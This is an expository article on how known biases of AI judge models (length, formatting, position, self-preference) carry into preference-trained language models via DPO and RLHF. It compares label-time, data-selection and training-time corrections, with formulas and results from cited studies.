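# Correcting known AI judge biases in the labels or in the training objective

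## How a judge's bias gets into a trained model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to give the kind of answers evaluators prefer. The evaluators used to be people, but many developers now use a second language model, the judge, because it can label large numbers of answers cheaply. Judges have known biases. Some favor longer answers, some favor bold type and bulleted lists, and some favor whichever answer comes first in the prompt. A model trained on a judge's labels learns these biases along with whatever real information about quality the labels carry.

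Developers who know about a judge's bias can correct it in the labels, in the choice of answer pairs, or in the training objective. Comparing these options requires understanding how bias in individual labels becomes a consistent bias in the trained model. For the standard methods, a short formula describes most of this process.

### From a prompt to a preference label

Preference training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. This starting model is called the reference policy, and training keeps the new model, called the policy, close to it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the actions are words. For each prompt, the reference policy or another model writes two answers. The judge reads the prompt and both answers, then picks the better one or scores each. The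 result is a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased on a prompt and pair of answers if its probability of preferring the first answer differs from a human evaluator's. They warn that mixing a few human labels into a large volume of judge labels does not in general correct the bias and may even reinforce it.

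Their definition uses human preference as the standard, which is convenient but slightly understates the judge's bias, since people also tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Most corrections use a narrower notion, the spurious feature, which is a property of an answer that predicts the label without making the answer better.

### From labels to a policy

There are two common routes from preference pairs to a trained policy, and both usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

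P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r(x, y) is the reward, a hidden score for how good an answer is. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The difference in reward is the log-odds of the preference, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or about 73 wins in 100.

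On the older route, developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. β sets the size of the penalty per unit of KL. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves some variety.

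This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by −β gives the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The divergence is smallest, and the objective therefore largest, when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by exp(reward/β).

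Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it, and their method, DPO, is the second route. They solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

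L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The chosen answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. An answer's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample from the policy during training. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step's weight is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

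On either route, the judge affects training only through which answer it labels "chosen". A pair that the judge decided by length affects the loss in the same way as a pair that it decided by accuracy.

### The biases that judges are known to have

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt, usually the first place. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. On average, they picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Small judges have most of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half, with results ranging from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

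Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer of two equally good answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter answer. A correction that assumes every judge prefers longer answers would therefore make some judges more biased.

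Format bias is a preference for markup such as bold type, lists or links when the content is the same. On the same scale, Soumik found a preference for markdown over plain prose of between 0.10 and 0.76, and it was larger than the position bias in all five judges. Two human annotators who saw 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers with a given formatting pattern, removed it and asked judges to compare the two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time.

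*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models. This bias often extends to related models with a similar style. In *PRIMEAPE*, it ranges from 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and answer-writing model. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points, while LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavored its own.

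### Why a one-sided error does not average out

Suppose a judge makes random mistakes, marking the wrong answer in a minority of pairs. When two answers are equally good, the labels still split evenly. When one is better, it wins less often than it should, but still more often than it loses. With enough pairs, the mistakes average out and the ranking is still correct.

A length bias pushes a judge toward the longer answer in every close call. A judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time will pick it about 65 times in 100 such pairs, give or take 5, and about 6,500 times in 10,000, give or take 50. More pairs only make the estimate of the bias more precise. More judges do not help either if they have the same bias, because biases that evaluators share "do not average out" (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026, *BA-DPO*). In Bradley-Terry terms, the judge labels as if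 the longer answer's reward were higher by some constant c, and a reward model or DPO policy that fits the labels well will reproduce c as though it were quality.

Position bias is a partial exception. If the developer randomizes the display order, an answer's position is unrelated to its length, quality or any other property, so the bias acts as noise, which still weakens the signal. *OSCAR* (2026), a statistical model of judge comparisons, calculates that if a judge has a true sensitivity to quality of 1 and a position effect of 1, a fit that omits position will estimate the sensitivity at 0.528. If the order is not random, for instance because a script always puts the newer model's answer first, the policy will learn whatever distinguishes that model's answers.

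A reward model can learn a bias that appears in only a small share of its labels. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 71,600 preference pairs and deleted every sample that contained bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with bold type or a list always won against the same answer without it. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. This is probably partly because the added pairs differ only in format, so no other feature can predict their labels.

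The bias then carried over to the policies. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model on labels from each of four of these reward models, and all four resulting policies used more bold type and lists than the original model. This included the policy whose reward model was trained without any added pairs.

### The 65-in-100 judge

The running example is a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. Its bias in log-odds is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. On Soumik's scale, its bias would be +0.30 if it never called a tie, which is between the values for his two Gemini judges. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, but that figure measures something different because the longer answer really was better in many of those comparisons. People chose the longer answer in 60.2% of the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons.

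Take one prompt and two equally good answers to it, one long and one short. The judge labels as if the long one had a reward higher by 0.62. Writing the exact solution for each answer and dividing one by the other removes Z(x) and the shared quality, and leaves

π_opt(long)/π_opt(short) = π_ref(long)/π_ref(short) × exp(0.62/β)

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarization. The two values give very different policies.

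| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the odds of the longer answer | about 3.5 | about 490 |
| Share of longer answers, if the reference policy gives 50 in 100 | 78 in 100 | 99.8 in 100 |

So the optimal policy raises the judge's odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1, to the power 1/β rather than copying them. This is desirable when the labels are right, because a slight but consistent preference for correct answers should teach the model to strongly favor them. But the objective treats a length bias of 0.62 the same way as a real quality advantage of 0.62. A larger β shrinks both, so changing β alone does not correct the bias.

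Real training stops before the ratio of the long answer's probability to the short one's has grown by a factor of 490. Let m be the implicit reward of the long answer minus that of the short one. Over many such pairs, the 65 labels for length and the 35 against it combine into a net push on m proportional to 0.65 − σ(m). This difference is 0.15 at the start, when m = 0, falls by half when m is halfway to its target, and reaches zero at the target, m = 0.62. At β = 0.1, reaching that target means moving the log-ratio of the two answers by 6.2. Training falls short because the push weakens along the way and developers stop after a fixed number of small steps. Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias of about 1.0 in log-odds and trained with DPO at β = 0.1. This took a balanced policy to a probability of 0.96, while the exact optimum is above 0.9999. They attribute a similar shortfall in a follow-up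 experiment to the training budget.

The formula also lets the probability of every answer change freely, whereas a network changes all of them through shared weights. "Longer" compares two answers, so a policy can only learn a proxy that describes a single answer, such as its number of words. The factor of 490 is best read as a limit that training moves towards.

This limit holds for only one round of training. In online methods, the policy writes new answers as it learns, the judge or reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the labeled answers. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary DPO at an equal number of queries to the reward model. Online DPO was about as biased after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO was after 60,000, and then became more biased. PPO, the most common reinforcement learning method for this purpose, also ended up more biased than ordinary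 DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra bias to continued exploration, which finds the reward model's weak spots more efficiently. Their online DPO runs also replaced the reference policy after every round, which at the exact optimum applies the factor exp(c/β) again each time.

### Where a correction can act, and what it can leave behind

The bias can be corrected at three points between the judge and the policy. A label-time correction changes the judge, its prompt, its inputs or its scores before training begins. In the example, it would bring the 65 closer to 50. Pair selection filters, reweights or adds preference pairs without changing the judge or the loss, for instance until long answers lose as often as they win among pairs of equal quality. A training-time correction changes the loss or the reward that the policy trains on. The simplest version would subtract 0.62 from the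 reward of the longer answer.

Any of these can leave an inherited artifact, a habit of the trained policy that comes from the judge's bias or from the attempt to correct it. One kind is leftover bias. If a better prompt lowers the rate at which the judge picks the longer answer from 65% to 55%, it removes two thirds of the log-odds bias and leaves 0.20. At β = 0.1, that 0.20 multiplies the policy's odds for the longer answer by about 7 at the exact optimum, so the policy can keep a large bias even when the labels look almost fully corrected.

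Overcorrection removes real quality or reverses the original bias. A developer who subtracts 0.90 to correct a length bias of 0.62 ends up with a judge that prefers short answers by 0.28. At β = 0.1, that favors short answers by about 16 to 1. Even a penalty of the right average size lowers the reward for answers that needed to be long.

In bias substitution, correcting one bias pushes the policy towards exploiting another. Suppose the judge favors both length and lists, and the developer corrects only for length. The policy can still fit many of the same labels by using more lists, because long answers tend to contain more lists and headings than short ones. Its answers then become shorter but more heavily formatted, and a developer who tracks only word count will conclude that the correction worked.

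## Separating length bias from real quality

In the 65-in-100 example, the two answers were equally good, so the judge's whole preference for the longer one was bias. In real preference data, the longer answer may contain a step, a caveat or an example that the user needed, and then part of the judge's preference for it is correct. "Remove the effect of length" can therefore mean either giving no reward for extra words themselves or making rewards unrelated to length, which would also remove the reward for including a step the user needed.

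### How content and length affect the label

Content and length affect the judge's label through three causal paths. The first goes directly from content to label, because the judge prefers a correct and complete answer. The second goes directly from length to label, because the judge reacts to the number of words, so padding helps an answer win. The third goes from content through length to label, because fuller content takes more words and the judge reacts to them. Length is a mediator on this third path, meaning that it carries part of content's effect on the label.

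A correction should remove the effect of length on the label without changing the direct effect of content. This removes the reward for padding and the bonus that full answers get just for being long. The corrected judge would give the same verdict if the same content were written in more words.

Developers can count words but have no comparable measure of content. Content is a confounder because it affects both an answer's length and its label, which makes the two move together. Suppose the longer answer contains a useful extra point in 40 of 100 pairs and wins 80% of those, while in the other 60 pairs the two answers are equally good and each length wins half the time. A judge with no length bias will then choose the longer answer 62 times in 100. A correction that forces this figure down to 50 has to take wins away from better answers or give short answers an undeserved advantage.

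Length is also part of quality for some prompts. An essay requested at 1,000 words should be about that long, while extra length makes the answer to a yes-or-no question worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that length mediates several mechanisms at once, while existing corrections act on length as a whole. They trace overcorrection to two causes: the correction is too large, or it removes a part of length that carries real information about quality. Scaling the correction down fixes the first problem but generally not the second.

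### Padding and information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) investigated what judges reward in longer answers. They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it by conditional entropy, which measures how much the answer adds beyond what the prompt already determines, and they found that it grows with word count.

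Hu and colleagues ran their experiments on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was the tested model, the baseline and the judge, so its ordinary answers score 50%. They first varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. They then varied information mass by asking for detailed answers, which raised the win rate to 65.8%, and concise ones, which lowered it to 16.0%. Human evaluators gave similar results, at 61.6% and 10.8%.

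Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects verdicts mainly through the information that longer answers contain. If so, much of the apparent length bias is a legitimate response to content. However, their evidence is too weak to establish this. Repeating an answer verbatim is an obvious defect, so the result is weak evidence of how judges treat fluent padding, and in Soumik's test two judges strongly preferred fluently padded answers. Entropy also does not measure usefulness, since an irrelevant digression can be as unpredictable as a necessary caveat.

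In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer probably contained more information, but the question didn't call for it.

### Prompts where length matters

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a correction should depend on the prompt. They call a prompt length-sensitive if people tend to want a fuller answer, as with "Explain to me like I'm five", and length-neutral if they want a direct one, as with a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model computes

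r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

Here q is a quality score, l is a length score, and w is a weight that the model computes from the prompt alone. Training encourages l to correlate with the number of tokens and discourages q from doing so. When w is near zero, the result depends almost entirely on q.

They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions, and compared theirs with an uncorrected model and two uniform corrections, Bal and ODIN. Bal changes the training data, while ODIN separates length from quality inside the reward model.

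| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Bal | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the test pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without independently judging what each prompt needed. Any model that stops favoring length will make more errors where people chose the longer answer and fewer where they chose the shorter one, so the opposite changes in the table's two error columns are almost automatic.

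Overall accuracy is more informative, but the uniform corrections may score lower on it either because they lost real information about quality or because they stopped copying a length bias in the human labels. The adaptive model learns w from the same labels, so it can learn where people favor longer answers but not whether they are right to.

Bu and colleagues also tested the models on questions from several Reddit forums. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and used the difference in accuracy to measure reliance on length. The adaptive model tended to rely more on length in forums where human ratings correlated more strongly with length. ODIN relied on length less than the adaptive model did.

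Bu and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained with the uncorrected model. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and Bal's won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o may prefer longer answers, which would help the adaptive policy relative to the other two because its answers were longer than theirs. Such a preference can't explain the adaptive policy's lead over the uncorrected one, whose answers were longer (the adaptive policy's were about 13% shorter). They caution that the problem they correct did not appear in every model and dataset they tried.

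### What the length-controlled win rate estimates

Another approach is to ask what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, do this with a regression on the judge's verdicts. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, they fit

P(m beats b | x) = σ(s_m − s_b + φ · tanh(ΔL/sd(ΔL)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

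The model term, s_m − s_b, is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the length term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing ΔL by its standard deviation puts different models on one scale, and the tanh function flattens for large values, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how strongly length is linked to winning. In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty.

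Setting ΔL to zero removes the length term. Averaging over the prompts then gives the length-controlled win rate:

100 · E_x[σ(s_m − s_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)]

This method estimates a controlled direct effect, the effect of switching from one model to the other while holding the mediator, length, fixed. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline still turns a 70% win rate into 30%.

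The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to manipulate through length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

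But the regression has no term for content. If a model wins more often on prompts where it gives a fuller answer, φ captures both the value of the extra content and any reward for the extra words. Dropping the length term then removes both. Each model also has a single φ for all prompts, so the formula gives length the same weight for an essay request as for a yes-or-no question.

Dubois and colleagues tested a deliberate attack on the metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The bad answers were now also the short ones, so the regression counted their losses as an effect of length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. The published version of the metric penalizes large values of φ, which lowers the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

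Hu and colleagues ran a more ordinary test, giving GPT-4 three different prompts and comparing the length-controlled win rate with human verdicts. They also built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark in which the reference answer's length falls in the same 200-word band as the tested answer's.

| GPT-4's instructions | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched reference |
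|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People's verdicts on the usual reference include the effect of length, which the length-controlled rate is meant to exclude, so it isn't quite fair of Hu and colleagues to treat the gap between the two as a failure of the metric. The length-matched column is a better standard, and the metric is within 6 points of it for the first two prompts. For the third, people preferred GPT-4's answers 58.9% of the time even at similar length, while the metric shows a tie. The adjustment seems to have removed about 9 points of real quality, although the two columns use different reference answers, and writing to a word limit may have changed the quality of the matched ones.

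Length-matched comparisons also suggest that length and quality often rise together in training. DPO lengthened the answers of Tülu 2 70B, an open model, from 184 to 267 words on average. It raised the model's win rate by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on the length-matched version, so most of the gain remained.

### Why labels alone cannot set the right level

A better regression or more labels would not remove the ambiguity. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any attribute of an answer, including length. Let δ(y) be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For length, they count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. Several annotators, who may be people or judge models, label the pairs. Annotator k adds a personal bias θ_k to the reward of any answer with the attribute, so the log-odds of choosing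 y₁ over y₂ are

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + θ_k · (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂))

If we add any number c to the true reward of every answer with the attribute and subtract c from every annotator's bias, the reward difference changes by c · (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)) and the bias term changes by the opposite amount. The log-odds stay the same, and so does the probability of every possible label.

Their Theorem 3 shows that this is the only ambiguity that the biases add. DPO already cannot detect a reward shift that is equal for both answers in a compared pair. The theorem requires that shared comparisons link all the annotators, directly or through others, and that each of these comparisons has only one answer with the attribute. The proof has two steps:

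- The loss is a strictly convex function of the log-odds, so all the best fits must give the same log-odds for every label.
- If two annotators judged the same pair, any change in its reward difference must be offset by an equal change in both their biases. The links between annotators extend this to everyone, so all the biases can only move together.

Corollary 4 splits each bias into the average over all annotators and a personal deviation from it. The labels determine the deviations but not the average. Comparing judges can therefore show that one favors length more than another, but not whether either favors it too much. With a single judge, we can't estimate the size of its bias from the labels at all.

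Accuracy on held-out labels of the same kind cannot distinguish length bias from real quality, because all the best-fitting explanations predict those labels equally well. These explanations can still lead to very different policies. Counting c as reward instead of bias multiplies the policy's odds for the attribute by exp(c/β).

Human data has the same problem. In MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 people, the longer answer won 73% of the comparisons in which it had at least 1.5 times as many words. All, some or none of that advantage (0.99 in log-odds) could come from bias rather than better quality, and the labels can't distinguish between these possibilities.

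### Two worlds with identical labels

Suppose a developer knows only that the judge picked the longer answer in 65 of 100 pairs. It could be that the extra length adds nothing of value and the judge has a length bias of 0.62 in log-odds. It could also be that the judge has no bias and the longer answers contain details that make them better by the same amount.

| | Padding world | Detail world |
|---|---|---|
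| Real advantage of the longer answer | 0 | 0.62 |
| Judge's length bias | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wins for the longer answer | 65 in 100 | 65 in 100 |
| Correct factor on the policy's odds of the longer answer, at β = 0.1 | 1 | about 490 |

Ordinary DPO moves towards a factor of 490 in both worlds, which is right only in the detail world. Subtracting 0.62 gives a factor of 1 in both, which is right only in the padding world. Subtracting half of that, 0.31, gives a factor of about 22, which is 22 times too high in the padding world and 22 times too low in the detail world.

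A second judge that picks the longer answer 55 times in 100 does not show which world is the real one. Its log-odds of picking the longer answer are 0.20, which is 0.42 lower than the first judge's in either world. That is a small bias of 0.20 towards long answers in the padding world, but a bias of 0.42 against them in the detail world.

### What outside information can decide

Trusted human labels are the most direct solution. Ferrara and colleagues note that a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased would determine the level, because θ_k is zero for those annotators. The developer would be in the padding world if trusted annotators chose the longer answer in 50% of the same pairs, and in the detail world if they chose it in 65%. A result of 55% would mean a real advantage of 0.20 and a judge bias of 0.42. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points,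 which is small enough to distinguish 50% from 65% with some confidence. Distinguishing 50% from 55% equally well takes about 900 labels.

Finding unbiased annotators is harder than collecting the labels. The human annotators in *PRIMEAPE* also tended to choose the longer answer. Treating them as unbiased would count about two thirds of the judges' preference for length (0.41 out of 0.61 in log-odds) as legitimate. That share may be too high if the annotators were skimming and rewarding answers that looked thorough.

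A developer can also get evidence by rewriting an answer with more words and the same content, then asking the judge to compare the two versions. In the padding world the judge picks the longer version 65 times in 100, and in the detail world 50 times. These labels resolve the ambiguity only because the developer knows that the edit added nothing of value. The method therefore depends on an edit that changes length without changing quality. Repetition damages an answer, as Hu and colleagues found with their pasted answers, and an added explanation may improve it. Ferrara and colleagues could strip signatures and markdown from answers before scoring them, but they had no equivalent edit for length.

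A developer can also state a target for the trained policy, such as how often it should give the longer kind of answer. If the reference policy does so at a rate p and the target is t, the reward to allow for length is

c = β · (ln(t/(1 − t)) − ln(p/(1 − p)))

At β = 0.1, raising the rate from 50 in 100 to 60 in 100 takes a reward of only 0.04, a small part of the 0.62 in the labels. Setting a target rate determines the outcome but doesn't show whether the labels' preference for length reflects bias or real quality. Ferrara and colleagues consider targets suitable for attributes with an obviously fair rate, such as whether a made-up signature has a man's or a woman's name. Length has no such rate, so they keep the reference policy's rate, along with any wordiness that policy already has.

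## Order swaps, reference answers and fine-tuned judges

An answer's position in the prompt does not affect its quality, so any preference for the first position is an error, and a developer can measure it without knowing which answer is better. The simplest correction at labeling time is to show the judge each pair in both orders, then average the two verdicts or discard the pairs on which they differ.

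### Asking twice

Suppose the 65-in-100 judge also favors whichever answer comes first, by 0.50 in log-odds. When the longer answer comes first, the two biases add up to 1.12 and the judge picks it about 75 times in 100. When it comes second, the biases partly cancel, leaving 0.12, and the judge picks it about 53 times in 100. The average is 64. Averaging over both orders removes the position bias but leaves the length bias almost unchanged, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

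Discarding the pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped makes the length bias slightly worse. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt and being shown first always helps an answer by the same amount, the longer answer wins in both orders in 53 of 100 pairs, the shorter one wins in both orders in about 25, and the verdict flips in the other 22. Among the pairs that remain, the longer answer wins 68% of the time. The discarded pairs were the close calls, which were split more evenly between long and short answers than the rest.

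Averaging avoids this. A pair with a split verdict can enter the training set twice, once with each answer marked as chosen, which brings the two answers' implicit rewards closer together. The longer answer's share then stays at 64%.

Both versions need two calls to the judge per pair, and discarding also loses data. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges gave the same verdict in both orders, where random guessing would give 50%. Across three benchmarks, the rate was 85.9% for GPT-4o and 64.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A developer who discards disagreements would therefore need about 2.3 calls per usable pair with GPT-4o and 3.1 with the Llama model. Randomizing the order and asking once takes only one call per pair but leaves the position bias in the labels as noise.

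### JudgeLM

Another option is to train the judge to ignore order, so that one call is enough. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) made an early attempt at this in *JudgeLM*. They regard judging twice as a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. Open models of the time also needed training just to produce scores consistently. Vicuna-13B, one of the models they started from, failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the test questions.

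They built the training data in four steps:

- They sampled 105,000 tasks from public instruction datasets.
- For each task they collected answers from 11 open models, added a reference answer, and drew two answers at random from the resulting set.
- GPT-4, the teacher, scored both answers and explained its scores. It did this once without seeing the reference answer and once with it.
- They set aside 5,000 tasks for validation and used the other 100,000 to fine-tune Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The resulting judges give their scores first and an explanation only on request.

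The GPT-4 data cost about $4,000. Afterwards the smallest judge could compare 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

Zhu and colleagues then added three techniques. Swap augmentation copies a training example with the two answers and their GPT-4 scores exchanged, so the same answer wins in either position. Reference support adds a reference answer to the judge's prompt and trains on the scores GPT-4 gave when it saw that answer. Reference drop removes the reference from a random part of these examples and substitutes the scores GPT-4 gave without it, so the judge learns to work with or without a reference.

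Each technique was tested on the 7B judge with only 3,500 training examples. The last three columns below show how the verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, and they add up to 100%.

| Training and test conditions | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict | Shift toward first answer | Shift toward second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no references | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
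| Swap augmentation | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| References in training and test | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| References in test only | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% | 2.8% |
| References in training only | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% | 5.7% |
| Reference drop, test with references | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% | 7.3% |
| Reference drop, test without references | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 5.6% |

Swap augmentation helped, but the judge still leaned toward the first answer in 15.3% of comparisons. Tripling the ordinary training data to 10,000 examples raised consistency about as much as swap augmentation did, to 78.3%. Reference answers reduced position bias more than swap augmentation did, probably because a judge that can check answers against a reference has fewer close calls in which position can affect its choice. They helped only when the judge had trained with them, and a judge that first saw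 one at test time became much more biased toward the first answer.

None of this corrects the length bias. If GPT-4 scored the longer answer higher because of its length, swap augmentation adds a second example with the same bias.

The agreement figures also need care because the 33B judge was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, so a perfect copy of GPT-4's biases would have scored 100%. The judge agreed with GPT-4 89% of the time in the main comparison and just over 90% in a test of scale, which Zhu and colleagues compare with a maximum of 82% between human annotators on another benchmark, MT-Bench. They say they checked and re-annotated the validation set themselves, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On PandaLM, a separate benchmark with human labels, the same judge agreed with people only 75.2% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 66.5% of the time, so the judge may have outperformed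 GPT-4 on that test.

### Training on counterexamples

To target length and similar biases directly, Park and colleagues looked for patterns in the mistakes of existing judges. They identified six biases besides position, including length. Another is concreteness, a preference for answers with numbers, citations and technical terms. A third is what they call empty reference bias. When a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, the judge ranks an invented summary above a request for the missing document.

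Park and colleagues then built training pairs in which the worse answer has the qualities that judges tend to overrate. In the off-topic method, GPT-4 writes an instruction that resembles the original but asks for something else, then answers it. This polished but off-topic answer is paired with a plainer answer to the original instruction, taken from a weaker model or an existing dataset. In the erroneous method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part, and GPT-4 checks that the answer is wrong. The researchers removed pairs that two existing judges both got right. They added the remaining 8,504 pairs to 268,000 ordinary comparisons, so the new pairs made up about 3% of the training set.

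Making one answer worse on purpose adds information that the labels alone cannot provide, because the developer then knows which answer is worse.

The test for length bias has 17 pairs, each shown in both orders, and the longer answer is always the wrong one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 23.5% of these 34 comparisons. Training on the ordinary data raised this to 76.5%, and adding the counterexamples raised it to 85.3%, which is only three more correct verdicts. The counterexamples helped much more with empty references, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 92.3%. They also raised how often the verdict was the same in both orders, from 79.5% to 89.0%.

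A reward model's accuracy on length bias rose more, from 41.2% to 82.4%. The same training lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 58.3% on familiar knowledge bias, a preference for well-known facts and sayings over what the user asked for. That drop is large, but the sample is small, with 8 more errors in 24 comparisons.

A judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on the length test, so the test cannot detect overcorrection. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they recommend the dataset only as an addition to other preference data. The change in the judge's length preference depends on the proportion of counterexamples in the combined data, and the method includes no rule for choosing that proportion. A judge could also do well on these pairs by learning to reject GPT-4's style, because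 GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers.

Swap augmentation looks less useful here than in JudgeLM. When Park and colleagues left it out, agreement between the two answer orders fell on one benchmark (from 91.9% to 88.5%), rose on another (90.0% to 93.2%) and barely changed on the third. Accuracy fell on all three, though by only 0.2 points on one.

### Bias passed from teacher to judge

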